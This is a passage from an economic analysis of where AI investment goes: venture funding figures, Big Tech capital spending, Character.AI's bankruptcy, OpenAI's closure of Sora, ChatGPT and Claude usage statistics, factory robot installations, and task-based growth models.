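Definitions of AI vary too. The OECD identifies AI companies partly through automated keyword searches of company descriptions and gets an AI share of 61% for 2025, while CB Insights gets 48%. For the first quarter of 2026, PitchBook's AI total is 77% of KPMG's worldwide total, while *AI as the Center of Gravity for VC* (2026), from the US law firm Fenwick, reports 61%. As more ordinary software companies add AI features and mention them in their descriptions, AI's measured share could rise even if investors keep funding the same kinds of company.

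Database providers revise old figures as they learn of more deals. KPMG first put worldwide investment in the last quarter of 2025 at $138.1 billion, according to InVenture's *Global Venture Capital Investment Peaks in 2025*. KPMG's next quarterly report lowered the figure to $128.6 billion, and the one after that raised it to $131.2 billion. The OECD warns that small deals are especially likely to appear late. Because giant rounds such as OpenAI's become public immediately, the latest quarter may look more concentrated in them than it was.

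Mixing databases can produce false trends. CB Insights reports $40.7 billion in robotics funding for 2025, an average of about $10 billion a quarter. Crunchbase reports $10 billion or more for the third quarter of 2026. Together, these figures suggest that robotics funding hardly grew, but the two companies may define robotics differently. It is safer to compare categories and periods within one database, then check whether a second database shows the same trend.

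### China and state funding

Chinese AI companies received $13.9 billion of venture capital in 2025, compared with $194 billion for American ones, according to the OECD. AI's share of venture investment has risen less in China than in other leading markets. The OECD attributes this largely to growing Chinese investment in companies it doesn't classify as AI, which work in energy, raw materials and utilities or in mobility and autonomous vehicles. The Chinese total may therefore omit some investment that another analyst would count as physical AI.

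State investors could favor physical automation more than private investors do. A government worried about a shrinking workforce or reliance on foreign suppliers may want robots in domestic factories, and it doesn't have to sell its stake within ten years. KPMG reports that government and corporate capital play an "outsized role" in Asian venture investment.

However, China's largest recent rounds look fairly similar to America's. Chinese companies raised $35.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, the most in 18 quarters. Among language model developers, DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion, StepFun $2.5 billion and Moonshot AI $2 billion. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, raised $3 billion. These four rounds made up 42% of the total, and none went to a company known mainly for robots.

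China may still support robot manufacturers through grants, cheap loans and tax breaks, none of which are venture deals. KPMG's total for China also combines state and private money, so it doesn't show what the government chose to fund. It may be true that American investors fund chatbots while the Chinese state funds factories, but confirming that would take evidence from government budgets and state-owned funds.

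### Attention products and industrial automation compared

PitchBook's data allow the fairest available comparison. Startups working on companions, games, streaming, social media and virtual events raised $698 million in a year, while those working on autonomous machines raised $29 billion in one quarter, or about $13 billion without Waymo. Among startups whose product is easy to identify, those building machines have clearly raised more venture capital.

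The comparison is weaker for industrial automation alone, because these totals don't show how much of the $13 billion went to industrial robots. But if only about 5% of it did, industrial robots raised as much in that quarter as those attention products raised in a whole year.

The hypothesis that capital favors attention products holds up mainly if ChatGPT counts as one. OpenAI's $122 billion round would then count as investment in attention products, and it is four times the size of all the quarter's robot deals combined. Whether ChatGPT counts depends on how OpenAI ends up making its money, which can't be determined from records of share sales.

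Venture capital is also a small part of AI investment. The OECD cites an experimental estimate that AI-related investment in the European Union alone, including internal spending by companies and governments, could have been as much as €294 billion in 2023, about 2.4 times worldwide AI venture capital that year. Venture databases leave out what companies spend on their own AI development, such as a car maker building its own welding robots or a social media company improving its feed. Meta's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was about 50 times what startups making companions, games and social apps raised in a year.

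## Company spending, revenue and choices about computing power

Venture records leave out what established companies spend on their own projects. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta made more than $515 billion in capital expenditures in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). AI startups raised about $496 billion over the same months, according to CB Insights. The two sums partly overlap because startups rent computers from these companies, and neither includes the salaries of Meta's AI researchers.

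### Capital expenditure in 2026

| Company | Spent in the third quarter | Forecast for all of 2026 | Advertising's share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion | about 9% |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195 billion to $205 billion | about 76% |
| Microsoft | about $45 billion | about $170 billion | about 5% |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135 billion to $145 billion | 98% |

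The spending figures come from Fitzgerald. Meta's advertising share is for the third quarter of 2026. The other three shares come from the companies' 2024 accounts, so they have probably changed. Microsoft's share excludes LinkedIn advertising.

The four forecasts add up to between $720 billion and $740 billion. If each company drew this money from its sources of revenue in proportion to their size, advertising would cover about $317 billion, or 43%. This is only a rough guide. Advertising probably pays for more than the estimated 9% of Amazon's forecast spending, because showing an ad costs much less than delivering a parcel.

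Most of the money goes to the general layer. Alphabet told investors that the vast majority of its third-quarter spending went to technical infrastructure for AI. Amazon expects most of its $220 billion in spending to go to Amazon Web Services, which rents computers to other companies. AWS received $51.1 billion of Amazon's third-quarter spending. Much of the rest presumably went to warehouses and delivery, including warehouse robots, so the total that many people interpret as data center spending also includes some physical automation.

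Capital expenditure figures also leave out some construction. Meta owns 20% of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, which should cost $41 billion together, and it will lease the buildings once they open. Up to $33 billion of that cost may therefore appear in other companies' accounts. By the end of September, Alphabet had also committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its planned capital expenditure for this year.

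### The cross-subsidy argument

On one view, it hardly matters that so much of this money comes from attention products, because industry can later use the models, chips and data centers that advertising pays for. A company that wants to run warehouse robots doesn't have to find financing for a data center if Alphabet has already built one with money from search ads.

Alphabet fits this argument well. It rents out computing power, designs its own AI chips (TPUs), and sells systems built around them. Building inventory for these sales used some of its cash in the third quarter.

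Meta's advertising revenue is funding Muse, an AI product that may pay for itself later. Muse launched alongside Meta's first frontier model and takes a lot of computing power to run. Meta expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and says it will be profitable once its sources of revenue have grown, a wait few startups could afford.

The later industry is ready to use AI, the less of today's computing infrastructure it can reuse. Alphabet says its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, and its data centers seven to 40. A chip it buys in 2026 to rank videos will be due for replacement around 2032. If robots don't spread through factories until 2035, they could use the buildings, the power connections and later versions of the chip designs, but probably not the chips bought in 2026.

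Critics of the cross-subsidy argument usually reply that a company's products still influence what it builds. In Meta's published results (Meta, 2026), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, describes the company's goal as "personal superintelligence for everyone". Serving billions of people on their phones requires a model that is cheap, quick and pleasant to talk to. Meta's apps give it no reason to collect the data about handling objects that a factory model would need.

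This reply is stronger for models and data than for chips. Amazon would lose customers if its computers were only good for recommending products, so it has to build for whatever those customers want to do, while Meta can build for itself. A dollar of advertising income therefore probably does more for industry at Alphabet than at Meta.

Spending on general AI can also lead a company to compete harder for people's attention. Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* points out that in the same quarter of 2025, Meta increased its investment in superintelligence, pushed more short videos to its users, and showed more ads on Facebook. The article argues that this was probably not a coincidence, since Meta had learned that investors want short-term results before they will tolerate long-term bets. If so, people spend more time on Meta's apps partly because of its investment in general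 models.

Advertising revenue may not cover much more data center construction. Advertising growth fell to its lowest rate in five quarters at Alphabet, and to 11% at Amazon, the lowest since Amazon began reporting advertising revenue separately in 2022, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026) ("Tech giants will spend $750 billion on AI despite a slowdown in their main businesses"). Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Over 12 months, the four companies' combined free cash flow was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier. They are increasingly borrowing, selling shares and signing deals for others to build data centers.

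Cloud customers are also paying for more of the AI spending. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose 48% to $33.2 billion in the quarter. If this growth continues, the subsidy from advertising will have mattered most in the years before businesses were willing to pay for AI themselves.

### How AI labs earn money and use their chips

OpenAI and Anthropic have no large advertising business to draw on. In late 2025, before ChatGPT carried advertisements, consumer subscriptions to it provided about 70% of OpenAI's revenue, and businesses provided about 80% of Anthropic's. Both companies have grown so much since then that these percentages may be well out of date.

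A lab has to divide its chips between research, training new models and serving users. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on serving users. Most of the $5 billion paid for experiments rather than the final training of models that OpenAI released. The split may be quite different now that many more people use OpenAI's products for longer tasks.

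A company can shift chips between these uses fairly quickly, so how it divides its computing power is a better guide to its current priorities than the money it raised two years ago. Labs rarely publish this split, so outsiders mostly learn about it when a product becomes too expensive to keep.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI runs an app for chatting with AI versions of fictional characters and celebrities. The company confirmed in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, in which a US court supervises the sale of the business. It blamed legal, regulatory and operational problems.

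Character.AI spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, $10 million a month in 2025 and about $7 million a month from January to August 2026. Monthly revenue from all sources, including advertising, peaked at $5.3 million. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) takes these figures from reporting on the chief executive's statement to the court. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) says instead that monthly revenue exceeded $5.3 million. But the company needed average revenue of about $7 million a month in 2026 to cover computing alone, and salaries and benefits added nearly $2.5 million a month.

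Several families sued Character.AI over their teenage children's suicides or self-harm, which makes its bankruptcy harder to interpret. According to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026), the company told the court that its legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy but that the business was unsustainable even without them. Koebler argues that many AI companies have similar costs, and that Character.AI's larger rivals survive because they can keep raising money or, in the case of Meta and Google, draw on advertising revenue.

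This supports the earlier point that an AI companion, unlike a video feed, costs money to run for every reply. People do want companions, since PYMNTS reports that companion apps brought in $150 million of mobile revenue in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier. But Meta earns that much from advertising in a little over five hours.

To save money, Character.AI stopped developing its own foundation models and adapted models that anyone can download. The company, which had once contributed to the general layer, now mostly depended on it. Its founders had already left for Google, which reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to license the company's technology, according to Song (2026), in *오픈AI 소라 문 닫았다* ("OpenAI's Sora has closed").

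The winning bid for Character.ai's app, brand and AI models was just over $32 million. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a license to some of the company's intellectual property. The court will consider both sales on December 7 and 8, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Google had reportedly paid about 50 times as much for technology from the companion company as its assets are fetching now, though the prices aren't directly comparable because the 2026 buyer is taking on a troubled app without its under-18 accounts.

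### OpenAI opens and closes Sora

OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates video with sound, on September 30, 2025. It also launched a social app called Sora, where people could make short videos, insert themselves and their friends, remix other people's videos and scroll through a feed. The app quickly became more popular than Vibes, Meta's competing feed of AI videos. Stratechery attributes this partly to how much people enjoyed making videos, as opposed to watching them.

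OpenAI clearly had TikTok in mind when it built Sora. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he had made himself "get addicted" to TikTok during development to learn how it worked. Constantin (2026) reports this in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* and adds that OpenAI shut Sora down in March 2026 because it used too much computing power. The product became unavailable on April 26.

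Song also mentions trouble keeping users. 杨 (2026) reports in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* ("OpenAI reportedly plans to 'revive' Sora") that OpenAI moved resources to programming tools and AI for businesses, and ended a planned Disney partnership worth about $1 billion.

Closing Sora could have made sense even if the app was profitable. Suppose its videos had brought in $1 million a day and cost $800,000 to make, while the same chips could have earned $2 million a day writing code, at the same cost. Sora would have made a profit of $200,000 a day, but OpenAI would have made $1 million a day more by using the chips for code. These numbers are invented, but the comparison applies to any company that is short of chips. Instagram has much less of this problem because users make most of its videos for free and the company only has to rank them.

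xAI and Google carried on with AI video, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*. The October 2026 article also reported that Sora might return. OpenAI was in talks with a startup founded by film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, former Sora head of research Bill Peebles and former Dropbox chief financial officer Sujay Jaswa. The startup would turn Sora into a professional tool and sell it to filmmakers. The two sides hadn't settled terms, and it wasn't clear whether the startup would get the model itself.

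If the deal goes ahead, Sora will have gone from a product that competes for people's attention to software for work in about a year, perhaps with much the same technology.

### What Sora suggested about OpenAI's plans

When Sora came out, some people took it as evidence that OpenAI no longer expected to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon. They reasoned that a company close to automating most human work wouldn't spend scarce chips and managers' time on funny videos. A few concluded that progress had stalled and OpenAI was becoming an ordinary internet company.

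Others thought OpenAI needed the money. Research is expensive, and a popular app could bring in revenue or impress investors. A company could build an app for these reasons whether it expected AGI in two years or thirty.

OpenAI gave its own explanation in *Sora 2 is here* (2025), which argues that systems that simulate the world will be critical for training AI that deeply understands the physical world. To generate a convincing video of a ball bouncing off a wall, for example, a model has to represent something about how balls and walls behave. CivAI's *Sora is helpful for AGI* adds that the app itself could help, since likes, views and comments would show OpenAI which videos worked, much as ChatGPT's users help it improve text.

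OpenAI closed its popular video app after six months and moved the chips to business software. A company that had run out of ways to improve its models would have little reason to do this, so the closure makes it less plausible that OpenAI is retreating into entertainment. But it doesn't establish that OpenAI expects AGI soon, because a company that mainly wanted to look profitable before going public would do the same.

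Sora also seems to have earned too little for the computing power it used. Money still seems to have driven the decision. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reports that OpenAI is under pressure to reduce its operating losses, reportedly $10.9 billion in the latest quarter, and that Altman had told staff the company needed to give up "side quests".

CivAI's argument about data now looks weaker, because OpenAI would probably have kept the app running in some form if people's reactions to videos had been very valuable for building AGI. However, OpenAI may already have collected enough of this data, since later reactions to the same kind of video presumably teach a model less than early ones.

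The world simulation argument is harder to judge. OpenAI told Shao that at the start of 2026 its researchers still thought the best route to better robots was to build on models like Sora. During the year, they found that they could apply the company's general-purpose models to robots directly. So OpenAI may well have been sincere in its original explanation and later switched to a different approach. But a company explaining a reorganization has an obvious reason to give this account.

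### Robots without a robotics team

Shao reported on November 13, 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its stand-alone robotics team. The researchers joined the main research group, and the hardware and applied robotics staff joined the product organization. OpenAI said this was meant to speed up its work on robots. The company is still developing a humanoid robot, which Altman hopes to show publicly in 2027.

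OpenAI closed a robotics team in 2020. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, later explained that there was too little data from robots and that other research offered a faster route to AGI. The company resumed robotics work in 2024 and worked with the robot maker Figure until February 2025.

This time, a general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, can perform some robotic tasks when researchers connect it to a machine. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI seems to regard robotics as "no longer a special problem". On this view, robotics becomes another use of a general model, as programming and legal work already are.

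Cost-cutting could explain part of the change, and running a warehouse requires far more than performing some tasks. Even so, the decision suggests that a company could invest heavily in the abilities robots need without recording any of it as robotics. An analyst who counted robotics teams, for example, would conclude that OpenAI had stopped investing in robotics.

The hidden amount could be large. If 5% of the four big companies' capital spending in 2026 supported models that control machines, that would be about $37 billion, nearly as much as the $40.7 billion in robotics venture funding that CB Insights counted for 2025. Nobody knows the real percentage, and it may be close to zero today.

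Spending on general-purpose AI doesn't cover everything an industrial robot needs. Someone still has to buy the motors, sensors and grippers, fit them into a building designed for people, and check that they won't injure anyone. A better model can make each robot more useful, which gives factories a reason to buy more, but a warehouse without robots can't use the model to pack boxes.

If general models turn out to control robots well, robotics startups might need less money, because they could rent the software instead of developing it. Recorded investment in robotics could then fall even as robots improved faster. Existing robots could also suddenly become more capable when a new model came out, since their owners would only have to update the software. The effect on the economy would depend on how many suitable robots were already installed, and estimating it would require looking at robot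 sales and factory construction as well as AI investment.

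## Records of what AI is used for

OpenAI and Anthropic publish statistics on what people ask their models to do, and an industry body counts the robots that factories install. Comparing these records with the funding figures gives some idea of whether people use AI for the things investors pay for, but each record covers only one company's customers or one kind of machine.

### Requests to ChatGPT

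OpenAI's newest data cover one million requests a month that adults sent to the consumer version of ChatGPT between July 2024 and September 2026. A language model gives each request one of 23 labels, which OpenAI groups into seven topics, and a separate classifier judges whether the request relates to work. No person reads the requests. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) examines all the published files and reports large changes. The first row below overlaps with the others because a request can be both about writing and for work.

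| Share of consumer requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Programming, mathematics and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |

Practical guidance has been the largest topic every month since March 2025. It covers how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and questions about health and fitness. Someone who asks how to fix a dripping tap is using ChatGPT for neither work nor entertainment, and will probably close the app once the tap is fixed. The fall in work's share is therefore weak evidence that people now use ChatGPT as an attention product. Requests for images and other media are closer to entertainment, but they make up less than a tenth of all requests, and some are for work.

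The fall is also partly due to the sample, which excludes Codex and company accounts. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) suggests that coding agents are probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) points out that people who used their own accounts for work often persuaded their employers to buy company ones. Each such switch removes some work requests from the data, so growing business use could lower the measured share of work.

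Even within the sample, the number of work requests fell only if total requests grew by less than 60% over the 27 months. Growth that slow seems unlikely, since ChatGPT went from about 700 million users in September 2025 to more than 1 billion by August 2026.

Comparing different releases of the data can also mislead. A 2025 paper by OpenAI and outside economists put non-work use above 70% of consumer requests by June 2025. Rijo notes that the newest release, which puts non-work use at 67.8% in September 2026, uses a larger sample and restates the earlier months. Anyone who combined the two series would think that work's share had grown since mid-2025.

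Personal use matters more to OpenAI now that ChatGPT carries advertisements. Only people on the Free and Go plans see them, and about three quarters of requests on the Free plan and 57.6% on Go are unrelated to work. This gives OpenAI a reason to welcome personal questions, but not necessarily to keep people chatting longer. An advertiser may pay more to reach someone who has just asked which running shoes to buy than someone who has been chatting for an hour. Whether ChatGPT becomes a product designed to hold people's attention depends on whether advertisers pay more for questions like that or for time spent chatting.

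The work that remains in the sample is mostly thinking and writing. In the first quarter of 2026, 21.6% of Americans' work requests were about making decisions and solving problems, 15.6% about thinking creatively, and 11.8% about writing up or recording information, according to *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026). The categories come from O*NET, a US government database of what people do in their jobs. Work use is also spreading across more activities. Across 74 countries, the average share of work requests that went to the ten most common activities fell from 56.0% in early 2025 to 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026.

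### Conversations with Claude

Anthropic's customers use its model, Claude, more often for work than for personal use. For the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations continuously and used a classifier to sort them into work, personal use and coursework. In Claude's chat product and Cowork, which handles longer tasks, personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. The share was lower in Claude Code, the programming tool, and among businesses that build Claude into their own software.

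Figures reported by The Decoder show that personal use of Claude also grew, from 35% to 42% of conversations in the chat product between November 2025 and February 2026. Coursework fell from 19% to 12%, while work barely changed, going from 46% to 45%.

Anthropic also tries to measure how much people delegate. It counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task, such as a translation, with little further input, and as augmentation if the user and the AI work on it together. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports a split of about 50/50 in November 2025, with augmentation slightly ahead. In the next edition of its study, Anthropic (2026) sampled a week in February and found that augmentation had become slightly more common.

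Automation can rise even while the split within chat stays the same, because people delegate more in some products than in others and may move their work from chat to agents. Someone writing a blog post in chat or Cowork typically goes back and forth with Claude 13 times, while the typical Claude Code session that produces a blog post contains a single human prompt. Anthropic rated Claude's autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5 and found it 0.37 points higher in Claude Code on average. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating the same tasks more fully, and the rest from different kinds of output.

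People in computing and mathematical jobs make up 4% of US employment but around 30% of Claude use. Workers in transport, food preparation and construction are underrepresented. The data on businesses that build on Claude include only requests sent directly to Anthropic, so they exclude companies that use Claude through another firm's cloud service.

Counting conversations also doesn't show how much computing power each one uses. Anthropic found that, among work conversations, building an app used more than three times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many. Personal conversations most often produce explanations and recommendations.

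If 40% of conversations were personal and each used a fifth as many tokens as a work conversation, personal use would account for only about 12% of the tokens. The true ratio is unknown because Anthropic compared tokens only within work, but office work probably takes up a larger share of the computing on Claude's chips than the conversation counts suggest. A similar correction for ChatGPT would have to include image generation, which can make a casual request use a lot of compute.

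### Time saved and time worked

If AI lets people finish work sooner, they might have more time for attention products, whose effect on working hours slows growth in Rachel's model. The evidence on hours is mixed.

Suh and Oh's 2026 survey in South Korea found that 51.8% of workers use generative AI and that working time fell by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half of a 40-hour week. But the time saved had little link to output, possibly because workers take longer breaks or spend the time on something that doesn't show up as output. Employers would also gain little from saved time they don't know about.

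*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) found, by contrast, that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer hours and had less leisure. It used American time diaries from 2004 to 2023. Jiang and colleagues attribute the longer hours mainly to AI making an hour of work more productive, which gives employers and workers a reason to add hours. The effect was larger where AI made it easier to monitor workers, and where competition left workers with little power to keep the gains.

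Both results could be right. If a lawyer reviews each contract faster, her firm may give her more contracts. The two studies also cover different technology. The diaries span two decades but end about a year after ChatGPT's release, so they mostly reflect older kinds of AI. Exposure measures what AI could affect in an occupation, whether or not a particular worker used it. The Korean survey is better evidence about today's tools, but the diaries are more useful for studying how the whole working day changes after employers have had time to adjust. Neither study gives a strong reason to expect work software to shorten many people's workdays and leave them more time to watch videos.

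### Robots in factories

Factories worldwide installed 603,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to Popa's *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026). The figures by country come from the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
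| United States | about 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | just under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | about 10,500 | +15% |

China accounted for nearly all of the growth in robot installations. Its factories installed almost 60,000 more robots than in 2024, while the total for the rest of the world stayed at roughly 249,000. Installations rose in the United States and India but fell in Japan and the European Union.

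Demand in China also varied by industry. Installations grew by 38% among car makers and by 44% in metal and machinery. In food and beverages they fell by 37%, after rising by 86% the year before. Popa reports that the federation's president credits China's overall success to a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago.

The table counts robots but doesn't show how much AI they use. A robot arm that repeats the same weld may run on a fixed program that an engineer wrote years ago. The table also excludes robotaxis and most of the humanoid robots that investors have been funding, so it covers a narrower and older technology than the venture figures do.

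The number of robots in use changes more slowly than the number sold. It rose by about 410,000 in 2025, or 9%, to a record 5 million. Since factories installed 603,000, they must have retired roughly 190,000, nearly one for every three they installed. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. If growth is steady, factories will install about 2.9 million robots over those four years. An AI model that needs new motors or sensors would reach only part of the world's robots by 2030, even if every robot sold from now on could run it. A model that works with existing machines could spread much faster.

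### Early losses in American factories

A factory can adopt AI without buying a robot, for instance by using cameras to spot defective parts. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when factories adopt AI. Working with the US Census Bureau, the researchers surveyed manufacturers about AI in 2017 and 2021 and linked the answers to nearly a decade of performance records for tens of thousands of businesses.

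Productivity fell at first. McElheran and colleagues found that a plant scoring one standard deviation higher on their index of AI use had 1.33% lower total factor productivity than a similar plant. This probably understates the loss, because the factories best prepared for AI tend to adopt it first. To correct for that, the researchers used differences in whether a lack of AI expertise had held a plant back, and estimated a loss of about 44%. The larger figure applies to plants that adopt AI if they have the expertise and don't if they lack it, and the researchers warn against applying it to digitally advanced manufacturers.

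Part of the loss came from rearranging production. Plants that used AI held more half-finished goods between steps, bought more industrial robots and cut jobs. Older plants did worst, and about half of their productivity loss came from abandoning structured management practices that had worked well, such as lean manufacturing routines, in which workers keep stocks low and deal with problems as they appear. Managers with a system that predicts demand may be tempted to drop such routines before the predictions are good enough to replace them.

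Early adopters that survived went on to grow faster. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labor productivity from 2017 to 2021. Greater AI use was also associated with employment growth of 0.8% over four years, while total manufacturing employment fell by 1.5%. Economists call this pattern, in which performance dips before rising above its starting level, a J-curve.

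McElheran and colleagues can't tell how long the dip lasts, because they don't observe the year each plant adopted AI and their performance data end in 2022. The later gains also exclude businesses that closed, so an owner deciding whether to adopt AI can expect somewhat smaller gains than the survivors achieved. The dip may now be shorter, since the technology they studied predates today's generative AI. The International Federation of Robotics reports that easier programming and integration are reducing the cost of deploying robots.

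An initial dip in profit can deter investors. Suppose an AI system for a factory costs $2 million to install and lowers profit by $1 million in each of the first two years, while managers rearrange production. It then raises profit by $1.5 million a year. The company could instead subscribe to office software that adds $300,000 a year from the start.

| Cumulative profit | Factory system | Office software |
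|---|---|---|
| After 2 years | −$4.0 million | $0.6 million |
| After 5 years | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |
| After 10 years | $8.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Ten-year value today, if investors require 10% a year | $2.9 million | $1.8 million |
| Ten-year value today, if investors require 20% a year | $0.5 million | $1.3 million |

The factory system earns far more over ten years, but a manager who reviewed both projects after two years would cancel it. It is also a worse investment than the software if investors require a return of 20% a year, because most of its profit arrives late. Late profits are also a problem for a venture fund that has to sell its stakes within ten years, especially if it invests in its third or fourth year.

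Accounts kept plant by plant can make the investment look even worse, because they miss gains elsewhere in the company. McElheran and colleagues estimate that when a company uses AI in some plants, labor productivity is 40% higher in its other plants, which don't use it.

Adjusting to AI takes work in offices too. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing jobs and workplaces around it, and most described few layoffs but less hiring. But an office worker can usually benefit from a chatbot before any reorganization, whereas a factory may have to stop a production line first.

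### Use compared with funding

The two chatbot companies' records leave out the most widely used AI. AI chooses almost everything people see when they scroll through Instagram, even though they send no request to a model. Meta's apps reach more than three times as many people in a day as OpenAI reports for ChatGPT over an unspecified period. If use is measured by how many people AI affects each day, it is weighted heavily toward attention products.

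When people deliberately ask AI to do something, they tend to ask for advice or help with office work. Work accounts for about a third of requests to consumer ChatGPT and nearly half of conversations in Claude's chat product, excluding both companies' coding tools. Factory work hardly appears in either figure, though a machine operator who asks ChatGPT what an error code means would count as using it for work.

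Neither kind of use follows venture funding closely. Startups that make companions, games and social apps raise very little, yet attention products have the most users, because Meta and its rivals built them long ago and pay for improvements with advertising revenue. Funding matches use more closely for general-purpose models. Investors put most of their money into model developers, and over a billion people use the models, for purposes the investors didn't have to choose in advance.

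Of these records, industrial robot installations track venture funding least closely. American AI companies raised about 14 times as much venture capital as Chinese ones in 2025, but Chinese factories installed about nine times as many robots as American ones. China has more factories, and factories generally buy robots with their own money or bank loans. The recent jump in robotics funding pays mainly for machines still in development, so even if they succeed, most won't appear in the installation figures for several years.

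## Simulations of how allocation changes growth

If AI investment keeps going mostly to AI models and office software while factories change slowly, output could rise quickly for a few years and then stall. Economists study this possibility with task-based models, which represent production as a list of tasks that people or machines can do. Estimates of how much AI could speed up growth vary widely across these models, largely because the models differ in how fast machines take over the remaining tasks.

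### An economy with two kinds of task

Suppose half of an economy's tasks are cognitive, such as accounting, and half are physical, such as laying pipes. C and P are productivity in each kind, and both start at 1. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output follows the same formula as the bakery's bread:

Y = 2 / (1/C + 1/P)

If AI multiplies cognitive productivity by 100 while physical productivity stays the same, output rises by a factor of only 1.98. Tripling both triples output. Even infinite cognitive productivity could at most double output, because physical tasks would still limit production.

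After the hundredfold improvement, doubling cognitive productivity again would add 0.5% to output, while doubling physical productivity would add 98%. By then, cognitive tasks would account for about 1% of spending, down from half. This is the price effect from Acemoglu's model, and it would give investors a strong reason to switch to robots.

They might not switch soon, because software is easier to improve. As an invented example, suppose a year's AI budget can raise cognitive productivity by 50% or physical productivity by 10%, and that splitting it raises them by 25% and 5%.

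| Where the budget goes | Output after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Growth in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to cognitive tasks | 1.20 | 1.77 | 1.97 | 0.9% |
| All to physical tasks | 1.05 | 1.23 | 1.44 | 2.8% |
| Split equally | 1.14 | 1.80 | 2.77 | 8.0% |

Spending everything on cognitive tasks looks best for four years. By year ten, the all-cognitive economy has almost stopped growing, while the one that split its budget is still growing at 8% a year. The ranking depends on the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work. If the elasticity were 2, so that cognitive work could easily replace physical work, the all-cognitive economy would produce about 18 times its original output after ten years and the split one less than 5 times.

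### What past automation suggests

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure weak links. In its model, a company gives a task to a machine once the machine becomes cheaper than a worker. The switch itself adds nothing to productivity because the two cost the same at that moment. The gain comes later, as machines improve at the task faster than people would have.

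The simulations use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. One reason to think it is below 1 is that computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, companies would probably have spent a larger share of their income on it as it got cheaper.

To measure automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On average, they took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

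The key assumption is that the tasks machines take over use at least as much labor, on average, as the tasks left to people. Jones and Tonetti defend it with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to do well at things people find hard, such as complex mathematics, and badly at things people find easy, such as walking. When a machine takes over a task that used a lot of labor, many workers can move to other tasks. Under this assumption, automation therefore accounts for more of the past growth in output per worker, and people getting better at their jobs accounts for less.

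On this accounting, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Machines' share of costs averaged 35%, so growth in total factor productivity since 1950 breaks down roughly as

1.2% ≈ −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

The −0.1% covers people's own improvement and everything else. If companies had kept using machines only for the tasks that machines already did in 1950, the United States would have lost 87% of this growth, even if the machines had improved as fast as they did. Most of the benefit therefore came from using machines for more tasks. Similarly, an AI system that can do a new task, such as rewiring an old building, may add more to growth than one that gets slightly better at a task AI already does, such as writing emails.

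These results rely heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true automation rate was half as high as estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the calculation no longer shows that automation produced most of the growth.

### Infinite productivity at some tasks

Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks make up a fraction s of GDP, output is multiplied by

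(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

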